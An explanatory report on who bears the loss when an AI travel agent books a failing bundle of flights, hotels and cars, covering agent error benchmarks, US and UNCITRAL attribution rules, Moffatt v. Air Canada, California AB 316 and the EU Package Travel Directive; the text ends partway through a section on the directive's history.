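# Who is responsible when an AI agent assembles a bundle of services that fails

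## How an AI agent puts together a trip, and who is involved

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out steps such as searching, booking and paying on a person's instruction. In travel, an agent finds and chooses flights and rooms, enters the passengers' details and pays, which travellers otherwise do themselves or leave to a human travel agent. Travel companies and AI developers both released such agents in 2026, and these products differ in ways that matter when something goes wrong.

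The agent assembles a bundle, which here means any set of services from more than one supplier chosen for one trip. A supplier is the airline, hotel, car-hire firm or other business that performs a service. The traveller sees one conversation and often one total, but the bundle usually involves several agreements with several companies. If the hotel is closed when the traveller arrives, the loss may fall on the business that offers the agent (the front-end company), the seller of the room, the hotel, the bank behind the card or the traveller. Who bears it depends on who did what, and at which step.

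### From a request to a booking

The agent first turns a vague request into exact terms. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, quotes Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to travel agencies, as saying that on a trip to New York the assistant "can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close". A request for a week on an island in spring leaves open the dates, the departure airport, the type of room and how much the traveller would pay for a sea view. The agent can ask about these details or choose them itself, and a wrong choice may lead to a dispute.

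The agent then searches for offers. A travel company's agent searches that company's own stock, while others connect to partner companies or read public websites. The consultancy Bain tested where AI models look for flights by giving three large language models 60 prompts that named no airline, covering the main markets of three large European carriers. The models went directly to airline websites only about 5% of the time. They frequently sent users to an online travel agency (a website that sells the services of many suppliers) even when the airline was the top choice. As a result, travellers often deal with an airline through another business, whether or not they wanted to.

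The front-end company decides how the agent ranks what it finds. James Byers, a product manager for Google Search, told the trade outlet PhocusWire that advertising does not influence Google's AI hotel results and that partners cannot pay to rank higher. He did not rule out advertisements later.

Once the agent has chosen, it has to enter dates, names, room type and extras. It can do this over a direct connection to the seller's reservation system or by clicking through the seller's website as a person would. The website route breaks more easily. Bain also tried to book with several large European and North American airlines and two online travel agencies, and counted an attempt as a success if the tool reached the payment page. No tool managed that reliably. Agents that drove a browser stalled on date pickers and fare selectors, sometimes looping for 10 to 20 minutes, and login checks and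 session time-outs cut off others. Even a page that works may lack what the agent needs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a test of sellers' websites, opens with an agent that has a fixed budget for three nights at a resort. The rate page shows a nightly price, includes a mandatory charge and omits tax, so the agent cannot tell from that page whether the stay fits the budget.

Payment brings in more companies. The card issuer is the bank that gave the traveller the card, and the card network sets the rules banks and sellers follow to settle disputes. The merchant of record is the business named on the card payment, which must answer refund claims made through the card. Card-network rules now cover purchases by agents, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, and some payment systems keep a mandate, a record of what the person authorised. If the traveller and the front-end company disagree about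 the instructions, the mandate may be the best evidence available.

Confirmation comes last. A booking exists only once the supplier's or seller's reservation system has recorded it, so a message in the chat is not enough. Nambi Palanivelu of Cognizant, an IT company that works for Travelport, told Mills that whatever the AI recommends, "the system of record has to commit". 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026), an article about a new travel assistant, listed wrong bookings and inaccurate confirmations among the known limits of AI agents. Work continues after booking because flights change and people cancel. Jordan considers delays and rerouted flights the hardest part of servicing trips with AI.

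The people and companies involved are the traveller, the front-end company, the developer of the AI model (sometimes the same firm), any online travel agency or platform in between, the suppliers, the merchant of record, and the card issuer and network. Some of the businesses in the middle will describe themselves as intermediaries, meaning that they arrange a contract between a customer and a supplier without being a party to it. Much of the dispute is about whether the law accepts that description.

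### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is the seller's own assistant, in which a travel company adds an agent to its site or app to sell what it already sells. The online travel platform Agoda is a current example. TTR Weekly's *Would you trust AI to book and buy a trip?* (2026) reported in September that Agoda had opened its AI Assistant to a select group of mobile app users, and on 10 November Agoda (2026) announced that the assistant combines planning and booking in one conversation. The front-end company and the seller are the same business, so the traveller has an obvious place to complain. The hotel and the airline are still separate suppliers.

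The second kind of front-end company has no travel business of its own and offers a general assistant. Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, handles flights and hotels differently. For flights, the traveller builds the itinerary in AI Mode and then buys the tickets on the website of the airline or a booking platform (Byers, 2026, *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*). For hotels, the traveller can stay in the chat to pick the room, review the cancellation policy and pay with Google Pay. The hotel or booking platform is the merchant of record and handles customer service. Google began rolling out hotel booking in the United States, in English, in August 2026, with partners including Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott.

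PhocusWire reported that this division of roles holds "for now" and that Byers indicated it could change. It also reported that partners receive only the data relevant to the booking, not the rest of the conversation. A hotel that receives a reservation for June therefore cannot know that the traveller typed May, and Google would have to supply the evidence of what was typed.

In the third arrangement, a personal agent logs in and pays with the traveller's own accounts. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, describes one example, Dots, as proactive assistants that work across a user's apps. It announces their extension to the cheaper Plus subscription worldwide and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reported that each Dot has its own cloud computer. CBS News' *Sam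 Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that, according to OpenAI, Dots can make travel arrangements. They can buy things through whatever accounts the user connects, as Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. The front-end company need not have any agreement with the hotel or airline, which may see only a login by an existing customer. Some suppliers object to this. United Airlines, for example, has banned AI agents from booking for customers, as Stoltz (2026) noted in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*.

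Some products, such as Vayo from Booking.com's parent company, are hard to classify because they use more than one arrangement. Booking Holdings (2026) announced on 17 November that Vayo could book every part of a trip, and Seyfferth (2026), in *KI-Agent Vayo bucht Reisen auch beim Booking-Rivalen Expedia*, found that this includes flights, hotels and hire cars sold by its competitor Expedia. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026), Vayo either orders through a direct link to the supplier's system or browses the supplier's site as a person would. If a supplier refuses third-party bookings, Vayo sends the traveller to that supplier's own site to pay. 商傳媒's *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026) adds that Vayo finds existing reservations in the user's mailbox and fills the gaps around them, and that its terms let staff or software ask a supplier for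 a lower rate on the traveller's behalf.

One trip arranged by Vayo could thus contain a flight booked over a direct link, a room the traveller had reserved weeks earlier and a car paid for on the hire firm's own page. Anyone deciding who bears a loss has to classify each booking separately. Few people book trips this way yet. Vayo is open only by invitation in the United States until some time in the first half of 2027, and AI tools accounted for less than 1% of hotel room nights as of August 2026.

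### Four legal words

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. A traveller who books a flight and a hotel from separate sellers has a contract with each seller, and typically another with the front-end company, formed by accepting its terms of use. Breach means failing, without a legal excuse, to do what a contract requires. A hotel that has no room for a guest with a valid reservation is normally in breach.

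Damages are money paid to make up for a loss. For breach of contract, the usual aim is to put the injured person where they would have been had the other side kept its promise, so damages can exceed a refund, which only returns the price. Courts generally don't award damages for losses that were too remote to foresee, and they expect the injured person to take reasonable steps to limit the loss.

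Agency is the relationship in which one person, the agent, has authority to act for another, the principal, and can make contracts that bind the principal. Despite the name, an AI agent is software with no legal personality, so it cannot owe anyone money or hold authority in its own right. The legal question is whether the booking counts as the act of the traveller, the front-end company or a seller.

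### A week in Madeira

This report uses one example throughout. A traveller asks an AI agent for a week in Madeira for two. The agent books flights for €700, a hotel for €1,400 and a car for €300, a total of €2,400. The example has four versions, and a different thing goes wrong in each.

- Failure A: the agent books the hotel for the wrong month, at a non-refundable rate. The €1,400 buys nothing of use, and the couple still need a room for the right week. The hotel has broken no promise, since it will have a room ready on the dates it was given.
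- Failure B: the hotel is closed when the couple arrive, and the only replacement costs €2,000. They have now spent €3,400 on a room that should have cost €1,400, so their loss is €2,000. A refund from the hotel covers €1,400 of it and leaves €600.
- Failure C: the agent has bought the journey on two separate tickets, one to Lisbon and one from Lisbon to Madeira. The flight to Lisbon lands late and the couple miss the other. The airline on the Madeira leg departed on time and has done nothing wrong, yet its ticket is now worthless.
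- Failure D: a company holding the couple's money becomes insolvent, that is, unable to pay its debts, before they travel. If one business took the whole payment, €2,400 is at risk. If each supplier took its own share, the exposure is only that supplier's part, for instance €700 with the airline.

Failure A is the agent's mistake. B and D can happen even when the agent put the bundle together exactly as asked. C falls in between, because a late flight is not a software error, but the agent chose the two unconnected tickets. Responsibility in each case also changes if the bundle meets the legal definition of a package, which carries special protection.

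### How often agents get a trip wrong

Researchers have measured how well agents plan travel since TravelPlanner, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) published in 2024. Its measures are still in use. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), for instance, reports how often an agent delivers a plan at all, how often the plan respects common sense and the user's firm requirements, and how often it passes every check, which is the figure a traveller cares about.

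On that stricter standard agents did badly in the middle of 2026. *TREK* (2026) tested 15 agents on complex trips and counted the itineraries that were feasible in full. The best agent, running on GPT-5.6, reached 46.2%, the median agent 6.6% and the weakest 0%. The leading agent passed every other dimension on at least 86.7% of the relevant tasks, but met needs that the traveller had left unstated on only 46.3%. An unstated need might be a hotel with a staffed desk for guests who land at midnight. Strong and weak agents differed widely on whether a day's journeys could be made in the time available. The best failed this check in 13.3% of cases and the worst in 93.8%. More deliberation or computing brought no measurable improvement. TechSpot reported that Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, a later model than GPT-5.6, so the figures for the newest products may well be better.

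Agents also lose track of needs the user has stated. *Trip+* (2026) tested models in multi-turn planning conversations and found that they often failed to carry earlier requirements forward. They also made mistakes in deciding whether to plan, ask a question or report that the request was impossible. Failure A could easily arise this way if the month was settled early and the agent lost it after a long exchange about hotels.

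Agents also often exceed the budget, though this is fixable. In *TravelEval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, kept to the budget in 31.1% of its plans and GPT-4o in 38.3%, while two comparison methods did so in 62.7% and 92.2%. These models are now old, and ordinary code can add up prices correctly, so a front-end company that lets an agent overspend a stated limit will find it hard to argue that the error was unavoidable.

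Agents score much higher when they are given a precise task on a single website. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested six agents on ten kinds of site. On the accommodation site, success depended heavily on the agent. OpenAI's agent completed 88.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude 87.2%, while the other four completed between 8.9% and 53.9%.

Even an agent that gets each of the three Madeira bookings right 88% of the time will get all three right only about 68% of the time, if the errors are independent. This is a rough estimate, because flights and cars may be easier or harder to book than rooms, and a traveller who checks each page before paying will catch some mistakes.

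The scores also depend on who runs the test and how. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) audited WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 websites, for inconsistencies in how testers apply it, then re-tested OpenAI's earlier web agent, Operator. Operator succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) used a harder set of tasks, all on booking sites, and found low success rates throughout, including zero on several sites. Agents usually got the location right, since they enter it early, but often missed later requirements, such as whether a hotel takes pets, because those depend on every earlier step.

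None of these tests measures how often paying customers get wrong bookings. The closest evidence is a survey by the company Greetwell, cited in *AI can plan your dream event* (Konsel-Taylor, 2026), in which one in six travellers who had used AI recommendations said the AI had directed them to a place or activity that did not exist. The survey relies on travellers' own accounts, and it covers recommendations, which travellers may not have paid to follow.

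## Whether the traveller is bound, and whose agent the AI was

The first question in a dispute over a failed booking is who made a contract with whom. In failure A, the hotel has a reservation for the wrong month and €1,400 of the couple's money. If there is a valid contract for those dates, the hotel can keep the money, and the couple must try to recover it from the front-end company. Otherwise, the hotel owes them a refund and the front-end company has much less to pay. No person at either end chose the wrong month, so a court must first decide whose act the booking was.

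### Whose act a booking by software is

Legal agency requires the consent of both principal and agent, and software can't consent. Lawmakers have therefore treated it as a tool and attributed its actions to a person or company.

In the United States, the main rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as software that acts without a person reviewing each step. The drafters commented that an electronic agent is a machine, and that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. An electronic agent and an individual can also form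 one, for example when a traveller clicks a button knowing that this will complete a purchase. The drafters wrote that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, even if nobody intended the particular contract.

The drafters' examples were simple, such as a carmaker's computer that reorders parts within limits the carmaker has set. An agent built on a language model is further removed from its user's intentions, because the front-end company configured it and the traveller gave it a sentence or two of instructions. The drafters expected something like this, and wrote that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition to match.

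The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The law was written with AI in mind, but it has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is, for instance through the rules of a platform that both have joined. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide to the text (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists facts that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

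Those facts can point to different parties when a traveller uses somebody else's AI agent, because the traveller gets the room and the front-end company controls the settings. UNCITRAL wanted the action attributed to whoever has the strongest link to it, which for a hotel booking will usually be the traveller. Article 7 separates attribution from liability and does not affect any claim the user may have against the company that provides the system, so a traveller can owe the hotel the price and still recover it from the front-end company.

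### When the traveller can undo the booking

Section 10 of the US Act lets an individual cancel a booking made in error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must notify the other side promptly on learning of the error, return anything received, and not have benefited from it. A business cannot remove this right in its terms. For example, if a traveller types June instead of May into a hotel's own chatbot, and it charges the card without showing the dates, the traveller could cancel even a non-refundable rate. The traveller could not do so if the chatbot had shown a confirmation screen, and the drafters hoped the rule would encourage sellers to add one. Similarly, the EU's Electronic Commerce Directive requires online sellers to give consumers a way to find and correct input errors before they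 order.

This part of section 10 covers only human errors. The drafters classed a case where the traveller typed May and the software produced June as a system error, and generally left it to the ordinary law of mistake. Under that law, when only one party was mistaken, that party can usually get out of the contract only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

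UNCITRAL's optional article 8 gives much the same result. A party cannot rely on an automated action if the person behind it could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew or should have known that. The couple wanted a room in May, so they have a fair case that they could not reasonably have expected a June booking. Proving that the hotel should have known this is harder, because a June reservation made by mistake looks like any other.

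### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A seller can hardly claim that it didn't know what its own software had told the customer. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in the Canadian province.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no requests after travel. Moffatt also telephoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt then bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied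 for the reduction within a week. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline was therefore responsible for what the chatbot said, as it was for everything else on the site.

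Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on, causing them to lose money. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but did not produce them, so that defence failed. Rivers set damages at the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges, or $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

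Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision, and an airline that produced its contract might have done better. The chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt chose and paid for the flights. Still, the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a seller's assistant that makes the booking itself, because the customer depends on it even more.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

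California's Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, which since 1 January 2026 has barred the argument that Rivers took Air Canada to be making. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), used *Moffatt* as its example of the defence, quoting a press report that presented Rivers's phrase "separate legal entity" as the airline's own words. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that defence.

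The section, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. This covers the model's developer, the front-end company and a hotel that uses AI to take bookings. It also seems to cover a traveller who is sued over what their personal agent did. A defendant covered by the section may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

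The bar covers only this argument. A defendant can still present any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can show that someone else was partly at fault. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it to exclude all evidence about an AI system. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), a later analysis for the Senate floor.

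AB 316 also does not create a new claim. The traveller still has to prove every element of an existing one, such as a duty of care, carelessness and a resulting loss. In failure A, a front-end company sued in California could not argue in its defence that the model picked June by itself, but it could argue that the hotel's system returned the wrong dates or that the traveller approved a page showing June.

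### Intermediaries that name the supplier and those that don't

Front-end companies have a stronger defence in an older rule about human travel agents. A travel agent who books a room for a customer, and makes clear which hotel will provide it, arranges a contract between the customer and the hotel but is not a party to it. If the hotel then closes, as in failure B, the customer claims against the hotel. The agent still owes the customer reasonable care in its own work, so if it enters the wrong month or forgets to send the reservation, the customer can recover the resulting loss from the agent. Package travel law overrides this division of liability if the bundle is a package.

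The defence of being only an agent depends on disclosure before the customer commits. Under the common law, the basis of contract law in England and most of the United States, an agent that hides that it is acting for someone else becomes a party to the contract. US courts usually reach the same result if the customer knows that there is a supplier but not which one. Naming the hotel for the first time in the confirmation email is therefore too late. If a front-end company's chat offers "seven nights with a sea view, €1,400" and the company takes the payment in its own name, it may be treated as the seller of the room.

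EU consumer law has a counterpart in case C-149/15, in which the Court of Justice held on 9 November 2016 that a "seller" includes a professional intermediary who has not properly informed the buyer that the owner is a private individual. Sabrina Wathelet had paid a Belgian garage €4,000 for a used car, and the garage gave her no receipt or invoice at the time, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2017). When the car broke down, the garage repaired it and billed her €2,000. She refused to pay, and the garage then told her that it had sold the car only as an intermediary for a private owner. This mattered because the EU guarantee on consumer goods applied only to professional sellers. Lexgo's *Professional intermediaries and the rules on consumer sales* summarises the judgment. National courts decide whether the buyer had enough information, and it makes no difference whether the intermediary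 earned a fee.

*Wathelet* does not make a front-end company the seller of a hotel room. The Court was interpreting the word "seller" in Directive 1999/44, whose guarantee covers sales of tangible goods, as CMS's *Definition of seller within the meaning of directive 1999/44* points out. The directive that replaced it is also about goods, whereas hotel nights and flights are services and car hire is not a sale.

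A national court could still apply the reasoning by analogy, because consumers who cannot tell who is on the other side of a contract cannot know what rights they have under it. The analogy is closest if the hidden supplier is a private person letting out a flat, since the traveller would then lose consumer protection just as Wathelet would have. It is weaker for a hotel, because the traveller keeps consumer rights against the hotel. The Court has also ruled on an intermediary for services in *Tiketa* (C-536/20, 2022), which concerned a ticket to a cancelled event. It held that a ticket seller acting for the organiser can itself be a "trader" under the Consumer Rights Directive. The seller must then give the buyer the information the directive requires, but this does not by itself make it liable for the cancellation.

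### The wrong month in Madeira

Suppose that in failure A the couple asked for a week in May, and the agent booked the flights for May and the hotel for June. If a similar room in the right week now costs €1,600, they will spend €3,000 on rooms instead of €1,400, a loss of €1,600. To limit the loss, they should first ask the hotel to move the dates. If the trip is a package, the Package Travel Directive has its own rule on booking errors. Otherwise the outcome depends on whose AI agent they used.

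The couple's position is strongest if the hotel runs the assistant. The software is then the hotel's tool, and the hotel's records show that the couple asked for May. The hotel therefore had reason to know of the mistake, and the couple can ask for their money back or claim for misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. But the payment page showed June. A contract depends on what each side's conduct reasonably conveyed, and someone who pays under the heading "7–14 June" appears to agree to June. *Moffatt* helps them less here, because Air Canada's correct information was behind a link, while the couple had the dates in front of them. A court that blames both sides may divide the loss.

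If an online travel agency such as Agoda runs the assistant, the couple also have to establish who the agency was acting for. If it took the booking on the hotel's behalf, the law generally treats the hotel as knowing what the agency knew, including the request for May. If it was acting for the couple, the hotel received an ordinary June booking and can keep the money, and the couple's claim is against the agency for its own carelessness.

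**A general assistant.** When a traveller approves a June booking in Google's AI Mode, the hotel receives only the data for that booking, so it can normally hold the traveller to it. The traveller could try to show that Google was acting for the hotel. According to Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services*, a law firm's blog post, terms of use that call the assistant a mere tool are relevant but may not decide the question. How the service works, what authority the bot has, what the consumer was told and how the confirmation works may also matter. But any authority, actual or apparent, has to come from the hotel, and a hotel that lists its rooms through Google has probably authorised it only to pass on bookings.

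That leaves a claim against Google for getting the month wrong. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a trader who supplies a service under a contract to use reasonable care and skill. In the United States, many courts reject negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship, so the traveller may do better to argue that Google broke a promise or made a misleading statement. A message such as "your hotel for the week in May is booked" would be strong evidence. The traveller's approval of the June dates would count against the claim, and the terms of use may limit it further.

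The hotel's position is strongest if a personal agent, such as one of OpenAI's Dots, books through the traveller's own account. Under section 14 of the US Act, the two systems can form a contract even if no person is watching. Section 10 gives the traveller little help because they made no error in dealing with the hotel's system. The hotel may also have shown a confirmation page, which the agent clicked through. The couple are almost certainly bound and will want the front-end company to pay the €1,600.

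The company that supplied the AI agent is likely to argue that the agent acted for the traveller alone. The traveller gave the instruction, connected the accounts and wanted the room, while the company had no dealings with the hotel and perhaps earned nothing from the booking. Similarly, the maker of a web browser is not responsible for what people buy with it. If this is right, the company supplied a tool and is liable only for a tool that was defective or did not match its description.

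The opposing view is that the traveller has hired a service. The company that provides the agent runs it on its own computers, decides when it must ask for approval, and can change its behaviour overnight, while the traveller has no way to inspect it. Two US rulings described in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) give this view some support. In a discrimination case against the software company Workday, a court let claims proceed on the theory that its AI screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it, which could make Workday directly liable. In March 2026 a federal court provisionally barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. That case was on appeal in June 2026 and concerns unauthorised computer access rather than contracts, but it is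 hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent's login is the user's own.

A court can accept both views because they concern different relationships. A human travel agent who books in a customer's name binds the customer to the hotel and still owes the customer reasonable care. Treating a personal agent the same way would let the hotel rely on the booking and leave the front-end company responsible for careless bookings. No court has yet decided this for a travel booking. The European Law Institute, a body of legal experts that drafts model laws, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*). Those rules may influence judges but do not bind them.

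### Unclear instructions

So far the couple have clearly asked for May. Suppose instead they typed "arriving 05/06", which means 5 June to a British reader and 6 May to an American one. The hotel's position does not change, because it never saw the message. The dispute is between the couple and the front-end company.

In English law, a human agent who follows a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction has not disobeyed it, as the House of Lords held in *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). Later judges qualified this rule for agents who could easily have asked what the principal meant. Courts may apply the same approach to front-end companies. The qualification would then matter more than the rule, because an AI agent can easily ask a question in seconds. A company whose agent guessed the month of a non-refundable booking would struggle to justify not asking.

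The rest of the trip often makes clear what the traveller meant. In Morgan Lewis's example, a traveller asks for an oceanfront hotel in Naples and the bot books a non-refundable one in Naples, Florida, although the traveller's flight to Rome shows that they meant Naples in Italy. In failure A, the agent had already booked flights to Madeira in May, and a few lines of ordinary code would have found that the hotel dates did not match. A front-end company that offers to arrange the whole trip can hardly argue that each booking should be judged separately.

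The traveller's case is weakest if the request could reasonably be read both ways and the agent displayed its reading before payment, for example "check-in Friday 5 June 2026", because approving that page settles the ambiguity. If the agent neither asked nor showed the date, the front-end company should bear most or all of the loss, since one question would have prevented it. If the hotel's data was also incomplete, a court may divide the loss among the parties.

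These questions depend on proof of what the traveller typed and what the agent showed, and the front-end company usually holds both records. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada was best placed to prove what the bereavement fare would have been but offered no evidence. The tribunal inferred that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A front-end company that cannot produce a record of the conversation risks the same inference.

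## Whether the bundle counts as a package under EU law

In failure B the hotel in Madeira is closed, and the couple are still €600 short after the hotel refunds them. If their trip is a package, one business, the organiser, is responsible for all of it, whichever supplier fails. If it is not, they have to claim against the hotel themselves, and the company that put the trip together may owe them nothing.

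To count as a package under Article 3(2) of the Package Travel Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2302 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), a bundle must contain at least two different types of travel service for the same trip and must have been sold through one of six routes. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/1024 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends some of the wording, but the 2015 text governs until member states begin applying the new version on 29 March 2029.

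### Two types of service for one trip

The four types are passenger transport, accommodation, vehicle hire and any other tourist service, such as a concert ticket, a guided tour or a ski pass. The flights, hotel and car in the Madeira bundle cover three of them. Two services of the same type do not meet the test, so the separate tickets to Lisbon and Madeira in failure C are not a package on their own. They can be part of one if the couple bought a hotel with them.

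A service that is part of another does not count as a separate travel service. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give the examples of hotel meals, a hotel pool, an airport transfer and luggage on a flight. A berth on a night train is part of the transport. Travel insurance is a financial service, so it does not count as a travel service. An agent that books a flight with a checked bag and an insurance policy has therefore booked one travel service.

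When a bundle contains only one of the three main types of service, such as a hotel booking, other tourist services make it a package only if they account for a large enough share of the bundle's value or are an essential feature of the trip. The 2015 article required "a significant proportion", which a recital put at 25% or more. The 2026 amendment writes "at least 25 %" into the article itself, so courts will no longer have to rely on the recital for the figure.

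Suppose the couple drive to the coast instead of flying, and the agent books a €1,400 hotel and a surf course. A €400 course would make up 22.2% of the €1,800 total, which is below the 25% threshold, while a €500 course would make up 26.3% of €1,900, which is enough. An activity reaches the threshold when it costs a third as much as the room, here about €467.

The €400 course can still create a package if it is an essential feature of the trip. A business that advertises "a surf week by the sea" makes the course essential, whatever it costs. The case is harder when the listing is neutral but the traveller typed "we want to learn to surf". The article covers a service that is advertised as an essential feature or "otherwise" represents one, which leaves room to consider the purpose of the trip. An AI agent's conversation log would record that purpose better than most booking systems.

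A course that the couple choose and buy after checking in does not create a package, even if it exceeds the 25% threshold. The recitals state that this exception should not lead to evasion by sellers who offer the choice of activities in advance but delay the contract until the stay has begun. The 25% threshold is irrelevant if the bundle already contains a flight and a hotel, because those are two main types of travel service.

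The Directive excludes three kinds of trip altogether:

- Trips of less than 24 hours with no overnight stay, such as a day return flight with a hire car.
- Packages that a club, school or charity offers occasionally, without profit and to a limited group.
- Trips that a business buys under a general agreement for arranging business travel, typically with a travel agency that handles all its bookings.

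A freelancer who books a work trip through the same chat service as a holidaymaker keeps the protection. An employer that gives its staff a general-purpose AI assistant has probably not made an agreement "for the arrangement of business travel" either, unless its contract with the assistant's supplier deals with travel.

### The six routes

The bundle needs to qualify by only one route. Under every route except the first, it can be a package even if the traveller has a separate contract with each supplier.

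| Route | What has to happen | Change in the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Single contract | One business combines the services, including at the traveller's request, before one contract covers them all | None |
| One point of sale | The traveller buys everything from a single point of sale, having selected it before agreeing to pay | None of substance |
| Total price | A business offers, sells or charges the services at an inclusive or total price | Separate billing expressly makes no difference |
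| The word "package" | A business advertises or sells the services as a "package" or under a similar term | None |
| Choice after contract | A business sells the right to choose among different types of service, and the traveller chooses later | None |
| Linked online bookings | The business that made the first contract passes the traveller's details to another, which makes its own contract within 24 hours of the first confirmation | Any personal data that identify the traveller as the customer will do; the 2015 text required name, payment details and email address |

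The point-of-sale route covers the ordinary online shopping basket. CBI's *The European Package Travel Directive* (2018), a guide for travel businesses in developing countries, gives the example of a traveller who puts a hotel room and excursions in the basket on a travel website and books them together. The choice-after-contract route covers gift boxes and gift certificates. A monthly subscription to an AI assistant differs from a gift box because it buys software and does not entitle the customer to a hotel night, although in both cases the customer pays first and picks a trip later.

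A company that sells travel through a chat can easily trigger two of the routes by accident. Travellers want to know what a week away will cost, so the company will often answer with a single figure, such as €2,400. That is an offer at a total price, and once the 2026 wording applies, splitting the payment into three card charges will not change that. Using the word "package" has a similar effect, as do similar terms, which the lawmakers said include "combined deal" and "all-in arrangement". A language model might well use such a phrase unprompted. After *Moffatt*, the company would find it hard to deny responsibility for the wording, though it could argue that one line in a chat is not the term under which it sold the trip.

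Agents also complicate the order of selection and payment. Suppose the couple type "book us a week in Madeira for up to €2,500". A court would probably not treat this as an agreement to pay, because it sets a budget, not a price for a particular room. If it did, the point-of-sale route would fail, because the couple would have agreed to pay before anyone had selected a flight or a room. The better view is that the couple agree to pay when the agent commits to the first purchase on their behalf. If the agent has settled on the flights, hotel and car by then, the condition is met. If it buys the flights before it starts looking for hotels, the condition is not met and the couple need a different route.

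It is odd for a traveller's rights to depend on the order of steps in a log. The law firm CMS criticised this feature of the 2015 rules in *The EU Package Travel Directive is no longer really about package holidays*, noting that small variations in website design or payment process could decide how much protection a traveller had. The 2026 amendment adds a fallback, Article 5a, for some bookings made one after another, but keeps the point-of-sale condition.

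The largest change is to linked online bookings. CBI's example is an airline that sells a ticket and then sends the customer, along with the customer's details, to a hotel site, where the customer books within 24 hours. Under the 2015 text, an airline could avoid creating a package by holding back the payment details. EU lawmakers concluded that this rule was too narrow. Under the new text, a telephone number or a social media account can be enough if both businesses can tell from it that they are dealing with the same customer. An IP address is not enough, because it identifies only a device. The law firm HFW expects more online bookings to become packages as a result, according to its August 2026 briefing *Revision of the Package Holidays Directive*.

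### Where the broad definition came from

The first EU directive on packages dates from 1990, when most people bought holidays from a brochure. It defined a package as a "pre-arranged combination" sold "at an inclusive price". Over the next twenty years travel businesses argued that trips assembled to order met neither condition.

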